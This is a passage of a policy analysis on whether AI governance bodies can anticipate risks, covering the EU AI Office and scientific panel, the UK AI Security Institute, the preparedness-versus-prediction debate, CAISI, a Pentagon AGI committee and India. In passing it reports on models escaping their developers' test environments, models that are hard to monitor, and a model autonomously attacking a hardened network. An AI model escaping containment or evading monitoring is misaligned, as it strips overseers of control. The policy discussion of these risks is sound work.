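The Commission's public accounts of the panel's work up to late November 2026 mention no qualified alert. The panel could have sent one confidentially, but its known work has been less formal. The Commission called a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control, models that are hard to monitor, and AI that improves itself. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, panel members then contributed to a list of questions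 for OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every containment breach by a model, any effects on the EU, and what they had changed since.

An alert would have added little here, because the Hugging Face attack was already in the news. The panel's power to issue alerts is more likely to matter when it knows something that the AI Office has missed or would rather not pursue. It is too early to judge whether the panel will find such things, because in November it was still deciding what to work on first in areas such as cyber risk, manipulation and biological weapons.

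The episode also exposed a weakness in the argument from access. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including those about computing power and test results. A regulator that relies on a company's own account has better information than a newspaper reader, but the company still chooses much of what that account includes.

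The investigation also raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Somebody could have asked that question while the law was still a draft. Asking it required no secret data, only time to think about how the law might fail, which enforcement officials seldom have.

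On the other hand, the panel's example suggests that a body can use confidential information without running the tests itself. Most of the panel's members work at universities, and all have signed confidentiality declarations. A government that created a separate foresight unit could give it similar access by law. It would probably have to, because companies that share unreleased models with a testing body would not welcome another group seeing their confidential information.

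### Risks that model tests miss

The main objection to relying on testers is that they measure what models can do now, while some of the most serious risks develop slowly and outside the models. If the imaginary AI office from the first example tested both of its suppliers' systems, each might pass every test, because the danger comes from how many public services use them. Testers can find out whether a model can do a junior accountant's work, but not whether firms will stop hiring junior accountants or what those people will do instead.

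Even for hacking, it is uncertain whether a model's ability will lead to harm. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview mentions sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber tests and that its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster. But safeguards may have helped, attackers may have needed time to adapt, and a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence of what will happen once such models are cheap and lack safeguards.

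One answer to the objection is to widen what the testing and regulatory bodies monitor. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework for ministries, courts, regulators and other public bodies. In its first layer, "capability intelligence", staff would continuously track how long AI systems can work unaided, which tools they can use and how reliable they are in particular fields, to notice when a new kind of harm or dependency becomes plausible. Another layer is a set of "if-then" triggers. For example, a benefits agency might decide that if AI agents become able to process a whole claim without a caseworker, no office may let them do so until an independent reviewer has approved it. Every three or six months, the agency would review incidents, near misses, model updates and its dependence on suppliers.

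That review would catch the contracts in the imaginary office, provided someone added them up across ministries. Xavier's categories of risk also include labour disruption and the concentration of power. Xavier warns against rules tied only to the scale of training, because developers now gain much of their progress from later refinement and from letting models reason for longer. The warning applies to the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, although the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Xavier has not tested the framework, and AISI's experience over the year shows that the framework's triggers would be hard to set. Without the limit on text, models now succeed so often on AISI's shorter hacking tasks that it can no longer calculate a time horizon. A trigger based on that measure would have needed replacing within months.

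EU regulators have begun to look beyond the models themselves. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* describes a stocktaking by the AI Office that covers incidents, industrial uses of AI and the automation of AI research as well as capabilities. But the EU's formal alert is poorly suited to risks that develop slowly, because it must concern a particular model. If sixty experts agreed that European hospitals depend too heavily on two American companies, they might still have no single model to name in an alert.

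The reply works best for dangers that come from a model's own abilities, such as hacking or escaping human control. A foresight unit without the testers' data would often be behind on these. To forecast dependence, effects on jobs and the concentration of power, a testing body would need economists, purchasing records and people who understand public services, and its engineers would have no particular advantage in working with them. AISI or the AI Office could hire such a team, but managers would have to keep it from being pulled into testing when a new model arrived with ten days left to test it.

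## The case for preparedness over prediction

In 2026, AISI's staff underestimated how quickly models would learn to break into networks, even though they see test results that almost nobody else sees. Some researchers conclude that governments should not plan around forecasts of AI. They would instead fund resilience, the capacity to limit harm, recover from it and adapt, because it is useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

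The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Many experts expect far more abrupt change, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will settle the dispute, so they look for policies that make sense to people on both sides.

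### Why probabilities may not help

To choose the policy with the best expected result, a minister would need to estimate how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, which car insurers have, or an exact model, which poker players have. Neither exists for AI disasters, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are just as uncertain. A rule that keeps powerful models in a few hands might prevent an attack, or it might leave everybody relying on the same few systems with the same weaknesses.

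Advocates of preparedness also object on political grounds to basing policy on predictions. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a disputed guess about a catastrophe will not persuade anyone who rejects the assumptions behind it. They want a policy to be robust, meaning that it should stay helpful, or at least harmless, if its main assumptions turn out to be wrong.

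Three researchers supported by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, reach a similar position in a short guide for policymakers. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an OECD blog post of 4 December 2026 that gives its authors' views and not the organisation's, presents the guide's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Officials face a risk when they can estimate how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and uncertainty when they cannot reliably estimate one or both. For example, nobody can say how much more often hackers will attack with AI's help. If officials wait for conclusive data, the technology may by then be hard to control, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. The guide therefore recommends reducing vulnerabilities, stopping harm from spreading, and keeping the ability to adapt.

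The case for preparedness over prediction fits rare disasters better than steady trends. In a 2026 RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues criticize most forecasting methods but think that trends in computing power and investment have some predictive value.

### What resilience would involve

Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure "no regret" if it helps regardless of how AI develops. They put three kinds of measure under that heading:

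- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- building the knowledge that good policy requires, through research funding, transparency rules for developers and more technical experts in government;
- direct defences, including early warning systems, incident reporting, and incentives for software developers and other defenders to adopt AI.

They keep a separate list of measures that could backfire, such as encouraging companies to release models openly. Open release reduces the power of a few large firms, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would still pursue it, but cautiously, and prepare to change course. This part of their case against prediction depends on a prediction about AI's future. If that prediction is wrong, open release could do great harm, so the policy is not robust by their own standard.

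A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan defended resilience against the American journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unexpected abilities may justify stopping companies from selling dangerous products. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they answer that such restrictions gain a few months at most, because freely downloadable models follow closely behind the best closed ones. They cite the early internet as a precedent. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage and teenagers took down leading shopping sites, but governments did not restrict access to computers. Instead, companies paid people to report flaws, automated their testing and got better at repairing software. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids. To prevent biological attacks, they recommend better screening of synthetic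 biology orders and tracking of dangerous materials, which would also stop attackers who don't use AI.

The hacking results of late 2026 make this work more urgent, but they weaken the precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders coped. Those tools find flaws, and a person still has to build an attack around them. GPT-6.2 Astra did both by itself on AISI's hardened network. If freely downloadable models can do that within a year, a hospital that needs three years to replace its old computers will be too late, and a few months' delay is worth more than the essay implies. (Its authors do accept that limits on access might help in the short run.)

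They acknowledge that governments have done little because resilience takes legislation, money and co-operation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a handful of companies by order. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents resilience as part of a competitive national AI strategy to make it more attractive. But ministers can postpone resilience as easily as they ignore a foresight report, because both bring benefits that come later and that often nobody sees.

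Resilience is also a poor answer to harm from which nobody recovers. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, argues that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that in two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop that overturns every assumption about what it cannot do. Society might then have no time to adapt between shocks. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of this, but that does not mean the probability is small.

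### Testing policies against several futures

The Centre for Future Generations looked for policies that Europe could adopt without first deciding which forecast to believe. Its method had four steps:

1. Its researchers collected more than forty candidate policies, mostly from their earlier work.
2. Seven staff members independently scored each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty.
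3. They judged how it would perform in five futures: Plateau, where progress slows; Big AI, where a few firms dominate; Arms Race, between the United States and China; Diplomacy, where an incident or evidence of catastrophic risk brings governments together; and Takeoff, where AI automates its own development.
4. The Centre kept the twenty policies that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to those in which the evaluators had most confidence and those they most often put in their personal top ten.

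The twenty policies include hiring AI experts at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure, and building a high-security European data centre. The Centre explains in which scenarios each policy matters most. Closer ties with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India would be essential in Arms Race but only moderately useful in Takeoff, where events would move too fast for diplomacy. The Centre marked a policy as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious drawbacks in particular scenarios, but it did not necessarily drop the policy.

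These explanations are more useful than the scores. All seven evaluators work for the organisation that wrote the futures, and the Centre calls the scores indicative. The lists of the six most urgent policies in its summary and conclusion have only four in common. Almost anything that gives a government more money, skill or equipment will help in every future, so a finance minister cannot use robustness alone to decide what to buy first. The Centre warns against choosing only some of the twenty policies, because they depend on one another. But most governments will have to choose, so the package is not very robust if it works only when complete.

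For a more systematic approach, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles for AI governance researchers, recommends computer simulations of how technology and society interact. The researcher varies the assumptions and looks for policies that do acceptably well on several goals at once. This can reveal which assumption makes a policy fail. But the researcher still has to specify the relationships in the model, and for AI many of them would be guesses.

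### Keeping options open

In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. It costs a little now and is worth more when the future is less certain. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply the idea to regulation. They think AI as significant as the Industrial Revolution is a real possibility within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that it will eventually need some regulation. Nobody knows when such AI will arrive or which rules will suit it. Like the advocates of foresight units, Winter and Bullock doubt that a government can wait for answers before building institutions.

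Winter and Bullock reject leaving AI to the market, because competition pushes companies to hurry and the worst harms would fall on other people. They also reject strict rules now, which could drive developers abroad and might regulate the wrong things. They want governments to prepare to regulate instead. Officials would have the power to collect information from developers and to update legal definitions quickly. Governments would also protect whistleblowers, share information with allies, build the capacity to test models before release, and set security standards for model weights, the files that contain a trained model. For the imaginary AI office, the equivalent would be a clause that lets ministries leave a contract early, which might raise the price slightly and might never be used.

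Winter and Bullock say that taxpayers would bear the cost and companies would hardly notice. That is reasonable for hiring testers, but less so for mandatory testing, which they also include. They also argue that if transformative AI may be near, virtually anything that improves the odds even marginally is worth paying for. That would justify nearly any budget, and it doesn't help a government choose between two good proposals. Their argument also depends on a rough forecast, because a government that saw almost no chance of transformative AI within decades would have little reason to buy these options now.

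### Triggers

An option is of little use without a trigger that shows when to exercise it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise their longer-term assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They would match the evidence to the decision. Governments can wait for visible effects on jobs before changing employment policy, but they have to base security measures on what models can do and whether those capabilities favour attackers over defenders.

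Both of their examples are harder to use than they look. The Government Office for Science's figures on task length imply a doubling about every three months. At that pace, the length of the tasks models can complete would grow from twelve hours in February 2026 to eighty hours, or two working weeks, in under nine months. A government that adopted the software trigger that February would have had until about November to decide how to respond. It would also have had to specify a success rate, because those figures count tasks that models complete only half the time. Only the companies can accurately measure the share of research that AI has automated, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to disclose it, so a government would first need a rule requiring them to report it.

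Crisis response needs preparation too. Chatham House, the British think tank, recommends that states draft commitments in advance so that they can act quickly in an emergency, such as one involving AI-enabled biological weapons. It adds that acting on those commitments would still depend on political will at the time.

### When a warning should change a decision

An example with invented numbers shows when a warning is worth having. Suppose there is a 5% chance that attackers will disable a country's hospital computers next year. A warning system raises the alarm in 60% of cases where an attack is coming and in 20% of cases where none is. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. After an alarm, the probability of an attack is 0.03/0.22, or about 14%. Without an alarm, it is 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6%.

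The minister's decision should depend on the cost of acting. If protective measures cost £10 million and would fully prevent a loss of £100 million, they are worth taking whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%. Cheaper measures would be worth taking at a lower probability.

| Cost of acting | Acting pays above | Best policy | Expected cost without warnings | Expected cost with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
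| £2 million | 2% | Always act | £2 million | £2 million |
| £10 million | 10% | Act after an alarm | £5 million | £4.2 million |
| £30 million | 30% | Never act | £5 million | £5 million |

When acting costs £2 million, advocates of preparedness are right that the minister should act at once, because the chance of an attack is above 2% even when the system gives no warning. At £10 million, the warning changes the decision, and foresight saves an average of £0.8 million a year. A team that costs more than that would need to inform other decisions as well. At £30 million, the minister should ignore the warning, even though an attack will sometimes follow, because about six warnings in seven are false.

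A government can improve its warnings or reduce the cost of acting. If analysts halve the false alarms, the chance of an attack after an alarm rises to 24%, and the yearly saving when acting costs £10 million grows to £1.75 million. If engineers instead cut the cost of acting from £10 million to £2 million, the expected yearly cost falls from £5 million to £2 million even without warnings, a saving of £3 million before paying the engineers. Before the cost of either improvement, preparation therefore saves £1.25 million a year more than better warnings, so it is the better purchase here unless it costs at least that much more.

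The calculation assumes that the initial chance is 5%, which is the step Narayanan and Kapoor object to. Suppose one expert puts it at 0.5% and another at 20%. After the same alarm, the first should believe 1.5% and the second 43%, so they would still disagree about spending £10 million. The first would not spend even £2 million. A measure is therefore much easier to defend as "no regret" if it has other benefits, such as protecting hospitals from ordinary criminals. Estimating the system's hit rate and false-alarm rate would also require a track record, which forecasters of rare AI disasters do not have.

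### Whether preparedness needs foresight

Defenders of foresight accept much of this but argue that nobody can choose a robust policy or a trigger without describing some futures. Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts to build scenarios rather than plan around a single date. They compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. The Centre for Future Generations needed five futures to choose its twenty policies, and also urges national governments to strengthen their foresight capacity. Even Narayanan and Kapoor include early warning systems among their no-regret measures.

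The imaginary AI office can illustrate the reply. Suppose it has three ways of buying AI for public services, with these invented costs over five years:

| Choice | Prices stay low | Prices rise | One supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One foreign supplier | £100 million | £130 million | £600 million |
| Two foreign suppliers | £120 million | £125 million | £300 million |
| A national system | £250 million | £250 million | £250 million |

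One common test of robustness favours the option with the smallest maximum "regret", the extra cost of a choice compared with the best choice in a given future. The test doesn't require probability estimates, but its result depends on which futures officials consider. If they consider only prices, a single supplier looks safest, because its largest regret is £5 million, against £20 million for two suppliers and £150 million for a national system. If they also consider that a supplier might withdraw, the largest regret for a single supplier rises to £350 million, and two suppliers become the best choice, with a largest regret of £50 million.

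Preparedness needs foresight but not point forecasts, and sometimes a little foresight is enough. A hospital can repair its software without reading a scenario, and a government could commission a set of futures every two years without employing a permanent team. But preparedness still requires some judgements of likelihood. If an official adds a future in which both foreign suppliers withdraw at the same time and either foreign option costs £600 million, the national system becomes the choice with the smallest worst-case regret. Before spending £250 million on it, the office would have to decide whether that future is plausible enough to plan for.

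## Whether AI governance bodies lack foresight capacity: the United States, the European Union and India

Advocates of foresight units say that most governments give nobody the job of deciding which futures deserve a plan. The table applies the five tests of foresight capacity to three governance ecosystems, meaning all the public bodies and advisers that shape AI policy in a place. The United States has two columns because its testing centre and a new Pentagon committee have almost opposite weaknesses.

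| Test | US: CAISI | US: Pentagon committee | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Mostly testing and standards | Explicit, but ends in 2027 | Partial: must monitor unforeseen risks | Weak: starts from evidence of harm |
| Skilled staff | 20 to 30 people in early 2026 | None of its own | Technical and foresight staff in separate services | An expert committee and a network of research partners |
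| Access to information | Voluntary agreements with developers | Military plans and classified intelligence | Legal power to demand documents and access to models | Mostly voluntary reports |
| Regular output | Has stopped publishing test reports | One report, due in January 2027 | Yearly foresight report on all EU policy | No regular series on future risks |
| Route to a decision | Informal, through the White House | Its members are the decision-makers | Strong for a dangerous model, weaker for wider risks | Advice to a group that co-ordinates ministries |

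### What CAISI has to do

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its tasks come from two lists. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced six in June 2025, and the White House's AI Action Plan added fifteen a month later. Mahmood sets out both lists, and the tasks fall roughly into four groups:

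| Kind of work | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 16 | Testing models for security risks, writing standards, advising agencies, organising a hackathon |
| Preparing for incidents | 2 | Adding AI to the plans and playbooks of cyber response teams |
| Long-term research | 1 | Helping to study how to interpret and control AI systems |
| Anticipation | 2 | Assessing international AI competition, helping to gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects |

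The two lists overlap, and another reader might group a task or two differently. But both tasks in the last group are mainly about foreign competition, and neither requires an estimate of what AI will be able to do in three years. No task on either list requires a forecast or a scenario.

Deciding what to test does take some foresight. CAISI and Scale AI, which builds AI evaluations, announced a partnership in February 2025, and their first test, DualChem, came out twenty months later. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. The test has 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. The best of about thirty models answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might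 be dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

CAISI's choice of chemistry was a judgement about the future, and perhaps a good one. But its task lists don't require it to record such judgements, compare chemistry with other candidates, or check two years later whether it chose well.

### Staff and money

By March 2026 CAISI had 20 to 30 full-time employees and had received $30 million since its founding in 2024. Mahmood compares this with commitments of $39 million to Singapore's institute, $36 million to Canada's and over $330 million to Britain's. These totals cover different periods, so annual budgets are a better comparison. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. That is about an eighth of the British institute's annual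 budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Ten million dollars is a small budget in this field. Paying 25 people $195,200 each, the highest salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in 2025, would use nearly half of it before the centre paid for any computing. Mahmood adds that the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000, so the centre cannot easily hire more experienced people.

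Congress may increase the budget. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored it, called that sum insufficient. He proposed $100 million and the removal of a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments, conceding that nobody yet knew the right numbers. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress will have to provide the money separately, because an authorisation only permits spending.

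The centre also has leadership problems that more money would not solve. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over as acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This turnover in directors makes foresight work difficult, because staff need to return to the same questions year after year.

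### CAISI and the White House

The centre has moved closer to the president's staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to work for Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If the centre still had 20 to 30 people, the three would be 10 to 15% of its staff. Two former officials also told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that the White House had recently begun asking the centre's officials to report to it informally.

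Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. Both may be right. An analyst who speaks to the president's advisers every week probably has more effect on policy than one whose report goes unread. But an informal arrangement can end without notice, and neither Congress nor the public can tell which warnings the centre gave or whether anyone acted on them.

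The president has also created a temporary body, the Super Intelligence Force ("Super Intelligence" is his term for AI). Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that it has no statutory authority. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it has asked the president's science and technology advisers to evaluate risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models.

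The advisers could do this foresight work well, and their report would reach people with power. But no one has to update it, and its three main subjects don't include the slower risks that model tests tend to miss, such as lost jobs or dependence on a few suppliers.

### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

US defence law gives the government an unusually explicit duty to look ahead on AI. In the *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the U.S. Congress told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), over several time horizons, and assess how adversaries may use AI. It must also write a policy for systems more advanced than any that now exist.

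The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The other members include the second-in-command of each armed service and the Pentagon's chief financial officer. Foresight teams usually struggle to get such officials' attention, but here the officials would write the foresight analysis themselves.

The committee has little time for the work, though. The law requires it to meet once every three months and to report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified part for the public. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. It has no dedicated staff or budget, and its members may delegate the task to subordinates, who can write a competent report but cannot settle a dispute between the Army and the Air Force over what to buy.

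As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met. Basumallik and colleagues caution that this is not necessarily a bad sign, because the law does not require the department to announce either step.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, is a member of the committee by law. On 14 May, six weeks after the deadline, he testified to a House subcommittee about his department's AI work. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, describes AI-enabled systems that had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets, a platform for frontier AI with 1.2 million users, and over 60,000 AI agents, but does not mention the committee. The omission suggests that preparing for AGI was not a priority for an official who would have to do much of that work. It doesn't prove that the committee had failed to meet,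 because he was there to explain his own office's programmes.

The Pentagon's reason for concentrating on adoption appears in a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. In it, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, argued that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend). Officers fighting a war may reasonably want working tools before AGI scenarios. But Hegseth's claim is a judgement about future risks, and even if it holds for today's targeting software, it might not hold for a system that can act without supervision for weeks. Congress created the committee to examine questions like that.

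Congress gave the futures committee a shorter life than similar groups, although looking ahead is the task with the least obvious end date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the act's AI subtitle has five provisions, covering the committee, the energy needs of military data centres, a ban on certain foreign AI systems, a framework for assessing models, and safe environments for trying out AI. The committee has to close on 31 December 2027, while the task force on trial environments will last until the start of 2030 and the team that assesses models until the end of that year.

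### Attempts to strengthen the committee

In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth asking the Pentagon to brief congressional staff within 60 days. In the letter, printed in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he asks how well the United States can predict the capabilities of Chinese frontier models before their release. He asks whether AI could become so good at AI research that one country gains a lasting lead, and how Washington would notice if China were close to that point. He also asks which signs, such as power use, cooling equipment or chip shipments, would reveal a secret data centre.

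These would be good questions for any foresight team, because most lead to something an agency could start monitoring now. For example, an intelligence agency could predict a Chinese model's test scores before the model's release and then count how many of its predictions were wrong.

In June, Representative Harrigan of North Carolina went further and proposed a permanent AGI Preparedness Initiative at the Pentagon in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026). Its staff would run scenario exercises and war games, write response plans for the crises they identified, and look for gaps in the department's legal powers. Within a year, they would have to plan how to build their findings into military contingency plans. At least half the technical staff would need graduate-level training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. An exchange programme would send staff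 to AI companies and laboratories for at least 90 days.

On paper, this proposal would pass nearly all five tests. It would also require the Pentagon to set measurable targets and explain to Congress why it missed any. But Harrigan would give the foresight work to Stanley's office, whose main job is spreading AI through the armed forces, so the law would also have to reserve staff for the foresight work.

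Public documents may understate American foresight capacity, because intelligence agencies presumably study foreign AI in secret. Even so, Banks writes that DeepSeek surprised much of the national security community. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, the intelligence agencies' best-known foresight team. The group had written the *Global Trends* reports on developments up to twenty years ahead.

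### The European Union

The EU's AI Office has a clearer mandate than CAISI. The European Commission created the office in 2024 and tasked it with monitoring unforeseen risks from general-purpose models, developing tests and investigating possible breaches of the rules. The AI Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. Officials could use that review to ask what should be on the lists in three years.

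The law only partly encourages such questions. To add a high-risk use, the Commission has to weigh several criteria, including how likely people are to use the system and whether reports or documented allegations show that the use has already caused harm or raised serious concerns. The official justification is proportionality. Companies pay for compliance, so the Commission should have evidence of a risk before it adds to their duties. This is a good reason not to regulate based on a scenario, but officials can still use one to decide what evidence to collect.

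Staff time is a more serious constraint. The Commission has put the AI Office's workforce at more than 125 people, but many of them fund research, support European companies or co-ordinate policy. The team that enforces the rules on general-purpose models had only 36 people in August 2026. It also faces another deadline in August 2027, when models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply. The Commission already missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk. Managers who are behind on legally required work are unlikely to assign their best engineers to a danger that might appear in 2030.

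The Commission also employs foresight specialists, mainly in its Secretariat-General and its Joint Research Centre, the in-house science service. They have helped to produce a strategic foresight report nearly every year since 2020, and the Commission's guidance on drafting laws explains how to use foresight. Researchers at the centre also provide technical support on AI. So the EU already has most of the people that a foresight unit would need. The weak point is the connection, because the foresight reports cover every area of policy and the AI Act does not require the AI Office to respond to them. The Commission could order an annual set of AI futures from its own specialists and make the AI Office answer it, without creating a new body. (The scientific panel's alerts cover only particular models.)

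RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations have called for an AGI Preparedness Report, which would address a different weakness, the uneven awareness of frontier AI among European governments. They insist that its leader have exceptional political authority, which implies that they don't expect another expert analysis to be enough. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness is a useful precedent. Draghi had no power to impose his recommendations, but he had run the European Central Bank and been prime minister of Italy, and the Commission built much of its economic agenda around them. A similar report on AGI could persuade governments to pay for a larger AI Office, but it would not reduce the workload of the present 36 people in the meantime.

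### India

India's government has chosen to base its AI policy on observed harm. In November 2025, its electronics and IT ministry published AI governance guidelines that rely on voluntary commitments and existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights. The ministry decided that the risks known at the time did not justify a separate AI law.

The guidelines provide for three main bodies. An AI Governance Group co-ordinates ministries and regulators, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises it, and the AI Safety Institute does technical work with universities and other partners. The guidelines also provide for a national database of AI incidents, which would help officials build a risk framework for Indian conditions. The action plan has short-term, medium-term and long-term phases without fixed dates. The bodies and the risk framework come first, then common standards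 and regulatory trials, and later new laws, if new risks and capabilities make them necessary.

The ministry's main reason is that it prefers responsible innovation to cautious restraint, all else being equal. It hopes AI will improve services such as health care and farming advice for people who have few alternatives, and who would also lose something if AI were delayed. It also wants to assess risk from evidence of harm in India rather than adopt another country's list of concerns. An incident database could reveal problems that foreign developers are unlikely to look for, such as a medical chatbot that gives bad advice in Marathi.

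An incident database contains only problems that have already occurred and that somebody has chosen to report. India's technology and outsourcing industry employs more than five million people. If AI took over most entry-level programming and customer support, companies might stop recruiting graduates, and nobody would file an incident report about jobs that were never advertised. India also depends heavily on foreign frontier models and has little control over how companies develop them. That is a fair argument against spending much on forecasting AI capabilities, but it is also a reason to study this dependence early, because India can still choose its suppliers and the terms of its contracts.

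The expert committee and the last phase of the plan both give officials some room to look beyond documented harm. But neither has set dates, so officials would miss no deadline if they never started the work. The ministry could correct this with little effort by asking the committee for a short public report each year on risks that have not yet caused an incident in India, and requiring the Governance Group to reply.

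### Why a mention in a strategy is weak evidence

Many governments have at least considered and written about foresight. A study of national AI strategies found horizon scanning in 65% of them and trend extrapolation, which means extending past trends into the future, in 40%.

They provide much less evidence about capacity. The same phrase in a strategy might refer to a permanent team, a single workshop held during drafting, or a promise that no one later funded. Someone coding the text would record a method in all three cases. Section 1535 would score highly in such an exercise because it mentions forecasts, several time horizons and adversaries' plans. Yet three months after the committee's deadline, there was no public evidence that the committee existed.

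The count can also miss real capacity, such as AISI's trend estimates, if no strategy document mentions it. A better study would ask each government to name its last three foresight products, how many people worked on them, and one decision they changed.

### Units, people or authority

The argument that AI governance bodies lack foresight capacity is strongest for regular work on risks that don't come from a single model. None of the bodies in the table has an established routine for estimating, say, how dependent public services will be on two or three AI companies in 2030. The claim that nobody is responsible for foresight is weaker, because the Pentagon has an explicit duty to forecast AI, the AI Office has to watch for unforeseen risks, and India's expert committee could take on the job without a new law.

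The United States is most obviously short of people for foresight work, and a new civilian foresight office would have to compete with CAISI for them. Adding five full-time analysts to the Pentagon committee would probably achieve more than creating a sixth or seventh body to write about AI. Foresight offices also need more protection, because an office whose leaders keep leaving and whose reports can stop without explanation will not build up a record. Congress could require CAISI to publish on fixed dates, which would cost very little.

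The EU needs enforcement staff more than it needs another foresight unit. It also needs a rule requiring the AI Office and the foresight specialists to work together. India lacks a clear instruction to do foresight work. Its ministry can reasonably keep its rules voluntary and still order someone to produce an annual foresight report, since the report would not impose anything on companies.

The Pentagon committee's report, due on 31 January 2027, will be a good test of whether a mandate can succeed without staff. A serious report would contain forecasts that can be scored later, list the signs that would make the Pentagon change its plans, and assign specific officials to watch for them. If the report mostly repeats the headings of section 1535, Congress will have eleven months left to ask for a better one.

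## How well AI progress and AI risks have been forecast

A committee that must describe AI's future over several time horizons, such as the Pentagon's, can survey experts, hire trained forecasters, consult a prediction market, model the growth of computing power or extrapolate a trend. Forecasters have applied all of these methods to AI for several years, and enough of their forecasts can now be checked to show which mistakes they tend to make.

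### How each method produces a number

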